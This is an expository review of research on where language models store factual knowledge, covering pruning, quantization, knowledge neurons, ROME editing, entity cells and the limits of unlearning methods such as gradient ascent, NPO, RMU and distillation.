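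Current models seem to have little room left, judging by how much text they train on. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more text, they memorised less of each passage and began to learn general patterns. One theory the paper mentions is that a model without enough space to store passages separately has to share information between them. The theory of superposition and associative memory left open whether models are this short of space. Current models train on far more text than they could memorise. If Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it saw nearly 1,200 tokens for every weight.

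Li also found that newer models do not hold more facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the factual score at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to make the flat trend in factual scores disappear, but none worked. If models had plenty of unused capacity, better training would probably have filled some of it.

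But a model can also miss facts because it rarely sees them. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about people who each came up less than once on average. The models learned almost nothing about these people, yet after 100 exposures to each useful biography, they stored only one-twentieth as much from those biographies as they did without the extra text. Most of the loss disappeared after 1,000 exposures. Web text contains a lot of similar material, so a released model may store far fewer facts than its weights could hold. Researchers can test this more directly by shrinking models and seeing what they lose.

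### What dense models lose when they shrink

Engineers can prune a dense model by setting individual weights to zero, usually those a pruning algorithm rates least important. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) tests two such algorithms on six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Removing more than about 30% of the weights harmed the recall of facts. Beyond that point, the models could still answer questions if the prompt contained the necessary information. In-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, survived the removal of 60–70% of the weights. Smaller dense models showed the same pattern when compared with larger ones.

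We would expect this if facts take up space in proportion to their number, while the procedure for using a prompt needs much less. It also suggests that those models could do without some weights, but only carefully chosen ones. The models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models typically train on more text per weight, so they may have fewer weights they can do without.

Quantization shrinks a model by keeping every weight but rounding each to one of a small number of values. Using 8 bits per weight (int8) allows 256 values, while 4 bits (int4) allows only 16. Allen-Zhu and Li applied both to models that already held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding to int8 did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to int4 reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model filled to capacity therefore doesn't need all the precision of 16-bit weights, but it loses well over half its facts at 4 bits,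 at least with the standard software they used.

Released models usually tolerate 4 bits better than this. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (*Saying, Not Knowing*, 2026) tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on the definitions of 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". In the most common 4-bit format, no model with a billion parameters or more lost a significant number of definitions. The comparison is rough because the rounding methods differ, but it suggests that these models, unlike the full models of Allen-Zhu and Li, did not depend on every bit of precision for this knowledge.

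At about 2.6 bits per weight, smaller models generally lost more. Those with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20–67% of the definitions they had given correctly at full precision. (One of them had no 2.6-bit version, so its result is for 3 bits.) Of the 19 larger models, 15 lost at most 14%, one lost 43%, and three stopped producing usable text. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 67% of its definitions, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 4%.

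After rounding, the small models could often still put a word in a sentence when they could no longer define it. Singh and colleagues also asked each model for sentences containing the word. The small model Granite-4.0-H-1B included it in 91% of cases before rounding and 89% afterwards, while its correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. Before rounding, it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". The comparison is limited because the prompt supplied the word and the scoring did not check whether the sentence made sense, which made including a word much easier than defining it.

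The knowledge that appeared least often in training was the least robust in these models, so difficulty alone does not explain the losses. When the team asked for definitions of 100 common words, all eight of the smallest models lost more of the rare words than of the common ones, and the difference was significant for six of them. Among the rare words, Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third.

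The study's two MoE models behaved more like large dense models than their active parameters would suggest. Granite-4.0-H-7B uses only about 1 billion of its weights per token but lost no definitions, whereas the dense 1-billion-parameter version lost 44%. LFM2-8B-A1B, with about 1.5 billion active parameters, lost 9%, compared with 30% for a dense 1.2-billion-parameter model from the same family. These are only two models, and the larger Granite model was already an 8-bit version at the start, but the results agree with the evidence that total parameters determine how much an MoE model can store.

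The large models' resilience does not show that they have spare capacity for obscure facts. A typical word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English, so a training text of 10 trillion words would contain it some two million times, while many facts about people and places appear only a few dozen times. However, compression does not always damage rare facts the most. Singh and colleagues cite experiments by Wu and colleagues (2026) on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in which compression removed a larger share of the original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones.

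Pruning can do more damage than rounding. A different Zhou and colleagues compared the two in a 2025 study that Singh and colleagues also cite. Rounding six small models to 4 bits reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while removing 75% of their weights reduced it by up to 48%. Removing whole experts resembles pruning because it deletes the information in the removed weights, whereas rounding keeps an approximate copy of every weight.

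General measures of quality can miss such losses. The usual measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). At 2.6 bits per weight, perplexity rose by similar amounts in Qwen2.5-7B (45%) and Granite-4.0-H-1B (48%), but Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%.

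## Experiments that look for single facts inside a trained model

Shrinking a model shows roughly how much its weights hold. To find which weights hold a particular fact, researchers instead alter one part of a trained model while it runs and check whether it still correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is". The first experiments of this kind, all on dense models, seemed to find individual facts in surprisingly small parts of the network.

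### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token. (Dai was later also the first author of *DeepSeekMoE*.) Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For every fact, they gave the model a sentence with the answer missing and calculated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer, in this case "Dublin". They set the neuron's activation to zero and raised it back to its normal value a in 20 equal steps. At each step they measured the slope, meaning how fast the probability of "Dublin" was rising with the activation:

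contribution = (a / 20) × (sum of the 20 slopes)

A single sentence also activates neurons that deal with its grammar or wording, so the team scored several phrasings of each fact, nearly nine on average, and kept only the neurons that scored highly in most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but that number partly reflects the method, because the team adjusted the cut-off for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average lay between two and five.

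Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the probability by 1.5%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

The neurons influence the facts, but zeroing them left 71% of the probability in place. Rewriting their outputs to favour a different answer made that answer the model's first choice in 34.4% of attempts, compared with none for randomly chosen neurons. Dai and colleagues had more success removing whole relations. When they deleted the outputs of the 20 neurons most often associated with birthplaces, perplexity roughly doubled on birthplaces and rose by 1% on other relations. For places of work, perplexity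 rose by 141% on that relation and 10% on others.

### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the point in the computation where the model recovers a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, they give the model a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and save all the running vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model probably no longer answers "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but put back the saved vector from the first run at one layer and one token. If this brings "Seattle" back, the restored vector carried the information the model needed.

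Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only up to 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of the name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

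To test this, they tried to write new facts into a single middle layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory of the kind described earlier. The key k* is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 random lead-in texts. The value v* is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. A search finds v* while trying to keep the model's completions of "The Space Needle is a" unchanged. ROME then changes the matrix W to

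Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The vector Λ is proportional to the difference between v* and the matrix's current output for k*. C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from directions that many other facts use.

ROME's update is an outer product, so it changes nearly every entry of W, about 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL. ROME confines a fact to one layer but spreads it over all of W.

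On 7,500 false facts, ROME almost always made the new answer more probable than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the correct answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) inserted the facts just as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. Editing through knowledge neurons had little effect, making the new answer more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before editing.

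These edits were precise, but writing a fact into a layer does not prove that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They also observed that edits work in only one direction, so editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

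If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, states correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation across facts between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits to layer 6 changed those facts too.

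Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict edit success across layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. However, ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance presumably comes from failures in that layer, and the near-perfect scores elsewhere leave little for tracing to predict. The result was still similar when they judged edits by rephrased prompts or by damage to facts about similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another set of facts.

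The result also held for other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely. Across all combinations of task and editing method, tracing improved the explained variance by at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. They state the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

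A successful edit may therefore leave the original fact in place. After an edit makes the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is, weights in other layers may still link the tower to Seattle.

### Several sets of layers for one fact

Tracing restores one place, or a few neighbouring layers, at a time. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for sets of layers that together suffice to retrieve a fact. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

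They first set an upper limit on which layers to search. They took the running vectors at the tokens of "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and copied them unchanged into all higher layers, so that the model could not process the name any further. The limit was the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German".

Next they tested which of the earlier layers they could skip. They ran the model on a second prompt, about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They then passed Merkel's vectors only through a candidate set of layers, feeding each layer's output directly into the next layer in the set. In the layers between, they inserted the vectors from the Bill Gates run. If the model still answered "German", the answer did not depend on Merkel's information in the skipped layers.

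The search started from the initial token vectors and jumped as far ahead as it could at each stage. In the paper's illustration, a jump straight to layer 5 produces the wrong answer but a jump to layer 4 works, and the farthest successful jump from there is to layer 8. The search ended when the vectors were enough to produce the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the resulting set minimal because removing any layer from it breaks the computation, although sets of other lengths may exist.

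They then repeated the search without the upper limit to see whether deeper layers could do the same job. They tested each model on 2,000 questions from the dataset that Meng and colleagues built.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average steps in the first set | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First sets that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average last layer of the first set | 4.61 | 7.97 |
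| Facts with a different, alternative set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in the alternative set | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative set | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The step count includes the initial token vectors, so a typical first set has about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. For about a third of the facts in each model, the model also answered correctly when the team joined the beginning of the first set to the end of the alternative.

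The vectors at the end of a set were necessary for the correct answer but often not sufficient. Replacing Merkel's vectors with Bill Gates's from that point upwards eliminated the correct answer in over 99% of cases for the first sets. However, supplying only Merkel's final vectors, with Bill Gates's in all the earlier layers, failed to produce the correct answer in 44.5% of cases in LLaMA and 56% in Qwen. In those cases, later tokens must also have read information about Merkel from earlier layers.

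This is good evidence that no single layer retrieves a typical fact. It is less certain that several layers store the fact, because one layer in a set might supply part of it while another only converts the vector into a form that the next can use. Hochman and colleagues also cannot tell whether the models use the alternative sets in normal operation. Their greedy search misses some combinations, so the true number of alternatives is probably higher. The depth of the alternatives also depended on the method. When the skipped layers received Merkel's most recent vectors instead of Bill Gates's, the sets were about as long as before, but LLaMA's alternatives ended almost four layers later.

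### Self-repair

An alternative route matters in practice if the model uses it when the first one fails. Researchers have seen something like this within a single run and call it self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the leading answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output for other prompts.

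For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose whatever they took from the removed layer. In one example, when the team replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 began to contribute more. Such compensation was usually partial. The model had not been trained with methods that randomly switch parts off, which could teach a network to compensate.

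A model can show self-repair without having a second copy of the fact. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanism in which a later part normally cancels some of what an earlier part adds. Suppose the earlier part adds 10 points to the score of "Dublin" and the later part responds by subtracting 7, for a net gain of 3. Removing the earlier part also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10, even though no other part has supplied the missing information. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in late MLP layers, which pushed the leading answer down less after an ablation.

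Normalisation can have a similar effect. Before the final step, the model rescales the running vector to a standard size. If an ablation shortens the vector, the rescaling magnifies everything left in it, including whatever favoured the right answer.

For these reasons, an ablation that does little harm cannot show that a part was unimportant. The 29% drop may understate how much Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons contributed, and some of what a model still recalls after an ablation may not come from spare copies.

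### Entity cells

The most striking evidence for compact access to facts comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026). In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they looked for MLP neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama or Paris, whatever the question about it. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

They chose 200 popular entities and wrote short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron and compared it with that neuron's usual level on 399 general prompts. A neuron ranked highly if its activation was both far from its usual level and steady across the prompts:

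score = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation)

The top neuron became the candidate entity cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in the first six.

To test whether recall depended on these cells, they multiplied a cell's activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. When they multiplied the Obama cell's activation by −3, their measure of recall for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By their test, changing the cell's activation substantially reduced recall for that entity specifically, without a general breakdown, for 131 of the 200 entities.

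The second test switched on an entity's cell without giving the model the entity's name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", the researchers set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities and then switched on a single cell. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable tokens. The model had correctly answered 109 of the questions about the 131 entities when given the real name. It answered 63.3% of these 109 when the matching cell replaced the name, and 1.8% with either a different entity's cell or the average vector alone.

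The same neuron usually responded to different forms of a name. The neuron for Barack Obama responded to most misspellings of his name, the one for the FBI responded to both the abbreviation and the full name, and the one for Paris responded to the name in several scripts. After Alibaba trained the model further to follow instructions, the top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities.

Other model families gave much weaker results. The counts in the table are out of the same 200 entities. An entity passed the second test if switching on up to five neurons restored a substantial share of the answer's normal probability and clearly beat the controls.

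| Model | Passed the ablation test | Also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 74 of the 75 successes needed only one neuron. In OLMo, ablating a cell also affected the control entity, so the damage was less selective.

A single neuron can recover the names of Obama's wife and birthplace, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every neuron serves many unrelated facts. The toy models of superposition allow for this, because the most important features sometimes got their own neurons, and the 200 entities are among the most popular in the dataset. Some neurons did serve more than one entity. Madrid shared a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. In each pair the longer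 name ends with the shorter one, so the last word may influence which neuron the method finds.

The neuron's weights may contain the facts about Obama, or they may only mark the current subject as Obama while weights elsewhere supply the facts. The ablation test cannot distinguish these possibilities, partly because it did more than remove the neuron. Deleting a neuron means multiplying its activation by 0. The test multiplied it by −3, so the neuron subtracted three times what it normally adds, which moved the running vector four times as far as deletion would. The result shows that a strong push away from "Obama" disrupts recall of facts about Obama, but the model might still recall them quite well if the neuron were only deleted. Recall of facts about other entities would be largely unaffected either way, because the neuron's activation for them is near zero and multiplying it by −3 changes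 almost nothing.

The activation test favours the second possibility. A neuron writes in the same direction whatever the question, yet the model gave different answers to different questions about the same entity, so later layers had to combine the cell's output with the question to produce the particular name or place. The cell's output vector could in principle contain several answers at once, but this is less likely because Hochman and colleagues found that many layers were necessary in a related Qwen model. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits".

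The 63.3% is also a favourable estimate. The team tested the cell on top of an average entity vector, which already indicated that some entity was present. For each entity, they tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200, and reported the best result.

A more decisive experiment would set the Obama cell to zero and then ask the model where the 44th president of the United States was born, or whom Michelle Obama married. If the model still answered correctly, the cell was an access point, and deleting it would not remove the facts. Unlearning methods, which aim to remove knowledge permanently, need this kind of check.

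### Influence without storage

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) makes a related argument about knowledge neurons. The paper examines the last MLP layer of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small and identifies 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as a system that adjusts predictions in general ways. Some push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", and others suppress unlikely candidates.

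Balogh then applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of them were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers had nothing in common. If the neurons stored separate facts, the top 20 should have differed from prompt to prompt. When Balogh set the top 20 to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts and fell for one.

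Balogh concludes that these neurons route information that attention has already supplied, and that the attribution method measures a neuron's influence on the output, not whether it stores the fact. A neuron that raises the probability of "the" relative to every noun has a large effect on the probability of "Paris" without storing anything about France.

The experiment is convincing, but it covers only one layer of one small model. Dai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in BERT, where facts of different relations shared almost no neurons and zeroing those neurons lowered the probability of the right answer. Balogh leaves open whether the BERT neurons store facts. Balogh also suggests that ROME changes routing instead of stored facts, but ROME edits middle layers, and Balogh found such a routing system only in the last layer.

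A neuron may also be the wrong unit to look for. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger list. In two Gemma-2 models, removing the most active feature from the running vector after an MLP layer lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing the top neuron. The features also responded more selectively than neurons to the facts in question.

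A fact can look scattered across neurons and still correspond closely to one direction, as the theory of superposition predicts. This makes the fact easier to detect and block while the model runs. Deleting it from the weights is harder, because the direction involves many neurons that other features also use. Chen and colleagues removed features from the vectors that pass through the model. Like causal tracing, their experiment shows what the model has retrieved by a certain point, but not which weights supplied it.

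### Modules in smaller networks

All these experiments alter vectors, neurons or layers. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked with individual weights, though mostly in much smaller networks. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that kept or deleted each weight. The mask's training rewarded performance on one task and penalised every weight kept. The surviving weights formed a subnetwork sufficient for that task. Deleting those weights from the full network then showed whether other tasks depended on them.

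One network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The subnetworks for the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between, so the network had partly separated the operations. Other networks had to add a to b and c to d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They learned a separate adder for each pair, although one would have been enough. When the researchers deleted the weights for the first pair from a simple feed-forward network, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy after the deletion was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

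The sharing of weights thus depended more on where inputs enter and outputs leave than on how similar the tasks were. The duplicated adders resemble the alternative layer sets in language models because in both cases training produced more than one way to do the same thing.

The team found narrower specialisation in a transformer and a recurrent network that translated commands such as "jump twice" into moves. Both networks had trained on every kind of command. A mask trained on only some combinations removed weights needed for the others, even though all the combinations followed the same rules. Some weights evidently served particular combinations rather than the general rules.

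Image classifiers also have weights that serve a single class. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of ten image classes, which removed weights used only for the tenth. Accuracy on the tenth class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others fell only slightly. Without the weights for "airplane", the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Deleting weights can therefore remove a subject, at least in a network with ten classes and spare capacity.

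Networks seem to share more weights between tasks when they have fewer free weights. In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After each task, the researchers froze the weights the network had used and left the others free. New tasks shared few weights with old ones as long as enough free weights remained. The last layer ran out of free weights first, and the tasks began to share its weights only after that. The freezing makes this an imperfect model of ordinary training, and the 20-word network of 1986 shared its units without any such shortage. But if a shortage of free weights encourages sharing, language models trained on trillions of tokens should share far more than these small networks did.

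## Attempts to remove a topic from a finished model

The surest way to remove a topic from a model is to delete the relevant text from the training data and retrain, but retraining a large model costs far too much to repeat for every deletion request. Unlearning methods aim for the same result by changing the finished model. They use two collections of text, a forget set that covers the material to remove and a retain set that represents everything the model should keep.

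### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. For each token of the forget set, it moves the weights in the direction that makes the right token less likely. Most versions add normal training on the retain set to limit the damage. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write this combination, known as gradient difference, as

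loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

where α sets how much the retain set counts. The forget loss has no upper limit, so the method can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the right answer.

In the small matrix that stores three facts in four weights, gradient ascent on fact 1 repeatedly subtracts a multiple of v₁k₁ᵀ. When the multiples add up to 1.5, fact 1 is lost, and the correct answers to facts 2 and 3 lead by half their former margin. When they add up to 3, the answers to facts 2 and 3 score no higher than the answer to fact 1, so all three facts are lost. Training on facts 2 and 3 during gradient ascent would prevent this but would also put back part of what it had subtracted.

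Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the pressure fade. It compares the probability that the model now gives to the forget text with the probability that the original model gave. If r is the ratio of the two, the formula that Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, use for the forget term amounts to

(2/β) log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a constant. At the start r is 1, and the push on the weights is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, it drops to 18% of that strength once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. A retain term again protects other knowledge.

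Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the running vector instead of the output. At one chosen layer, it trains the model to produce a fixed random vector v whenever it reads forget text, and its usual vector h₀ when it reads retain text:

loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·v‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the model's current vector and c sets the length of the random vector. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the topic. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt explain in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) that only the MLP weights of the chosen layer and the two before it change.

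*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes task-vector subtraction, which starts by training a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, the text about the topic to be removed. The method then measures how far each weight in the copy has moved, and moves the same weight in the original model equally far in the opposite direction.

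None of these methods first identifies weights that serve only the topic. A text about viruses also contains grammar, numbers and common words, and a gradient from that text changes every weight used to predict it. The retain term corrects damage only to knowledge that the retain set covers. RMU changes only three layers, but all other text passes through those layers too. Task-vector subtraction, in the form described here, has no retain term.

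### Testing whether the facts are gone

A model can stop giving an answer that its weights still contain. Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that year from its training text instead. Unlearning removes the fact only if nobody could tell from the resulting weights which of the two years the model had learned.

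To estimate how close a method comes to this, they used facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining cannot teach the model the test facts, so if it answers questions about them correctly, the information must still have been in its weights.

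The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years in which twentieth-century events happened, questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in subjects such as biology and computer security. Deeb and Roger tried to remove these facts with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. They then retrained the altered model and divided its accuracy on the test facts by that of the original model after the same retraining. This recovery rate was above 88% for facts learned in pretraining.

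Guessing gets about 25% of four-choice questions right, so the recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. A model that started at 60% accuracy and had a recovery rate of 88% would score 53%. It would have regained about four-fifths of its original lead over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

The retain term might have limited how much the methods removed, so Deeb and Roger also ran tests that allowed more damage to the model. They increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the years RMU was meant to remove. Retraining also often recovered the facts when there was no retain term, so the methods could severely damage the model's general abilities without removing the target information.

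Some unlearning methods worked better on facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people and then unlearned them. With gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was under 35%. This is close to no recovery, since a model that had never seen these birth years reached up to 31% accuracy after the same retraining. RMU's recovery rate remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. An unlearning method that succeeds on freshly taught facts, which many benchmarks use, may therefore fail on older ones.

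They also checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they trained it to unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays they wanted to keep was 82%. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

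If retraining a model on some of the removed facts also recovers many of the others, that is strong evidence that the information remained in the model. A low recovery rate does not prove that the information is gone, because the removal method might have hidden each fact by a separate change in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then not uncover the others. The test also requires knowledge that can be divided into separate facts, so it cannot measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

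The recovery resembles what Hinton and colleagues saw in 1986, when retraining their damaged network on some words also restored words left out of the retraining. In both cases, one broad change to the weights had suppressed many items at once, and training on some of them reversed it for the rest. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined this in networks that had learned logical clauses. An erased clause could return after training on unrelated clauses, and the weights moved back along almost exactly the same path they had taken during the erasure.

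### Recoverable or destructive

Zhang and colleagues changed only the question and left the weights alone, which avoids the possible objection that retraining, by changing the weights, produces a new model. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: gradient ascent and NPO, each with two kinds of retain term, plus RMU and task-vector subtraction.

They first measured how much each token of a question contributed to the answer, by removing the token and recording how far the answer's probability fell. One question asked what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted in 2023. Before unlearning, the model relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland" and answered 6.5%. Afterwards it no longer relied on them and answered 7%. When tested on news articles, the unlearned models still relied on roughly the same words for 70% of the questions they answered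 correctly, but for only 35% of those they got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then added a short reminder of the important words to each question. On average, this brought back 51% of the lost answers about news and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. They tried many combinations of words for each question, so some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. But a model that had lost the news articles could hardly have recovered half of the answers about them.

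Stronger unlearning tends to ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the methods penalizing every token of the text to be forgotten, including common words that the model needs everywhere. They find that existing methods either leave the knowledge recoverable or destroy general performance, with only a narrow and unstable range between the two.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

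These methods may fail because they only imperfectly imitate a model that lacks the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this by making the imitation nearly perfect. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero.

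The formerly bilingual model then learned Korean much faster than the oracle, although the two had behaved almost identically before this training. A third model, which started from random weights and also learned to copy the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The same happened when the knowledge to forget was multiplication and division. The two copies had nearly identical outputs and had learned from the same teacher, so the difference in their speed must come from what the old weights still contained.

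Distillation trains one model to copy another's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues distilled models that had undergone ordinary unlearning, with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions on the text to be forgotten as uncertain as possible. The new copies kept the useful abilities and were much slower to relearn the forgotten ones. Suppressed knowledge barely affects the outputs, so the copy has little opportunity to learn it.

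They also tried a cheaper version that starts from partly damaged weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0 the old weights are unchanged, and with α = β = 1 none of them remain. Distillation then repairs the model. A larger α made the repair take longer, but the model also relearned the topic more slowly. For Korean, this resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion. The strongest setting matched a model trained without the unwanted text, using 60–80% of the computation. In a test on hazardous knowledge with Gemma-2-2B, the method also slowed relearning, but general accuracy fell by nearly 5%, possibly because the repair used very little text.

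These experiments show that the remaining knowledge is in the old weights, but not where in those weights it is stored. The noise shrinks and randomly perturbs every weight alike, so it would degrade a fact stored in ten neurons as well as one spread over the whole network. The experiments also show that removing knowledge without knowing its location requires replacing or damaging nearly all the weights, then using more compute to rebuild what was worth keeping.

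### The router as an escape route

In an MoE model, unlearning can lower its loss by changing which experts the router selects, instead of erasing what the experts hold about a topic. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU to two MoE models and found that they usually lost more general ability than two dense models did. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score on hazardous questions from 42% to 30%, but also lowered its MMLU score from 60% to 34%.

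Zhuang and colleagues recorded which experts processed the forget text as unlearning went on. The selection drifted steadily away from the original experts. The replacements had not held the target knowledge, but unlearning damaged their other abilities because they now processed the forget text. The original experts ran less often, and an expert receives no gradient when it does not run, so its knowledge stays intact. Freezing the router did not stop the drift, because the selection also depends on the running vector, which changes when earlier layers change.

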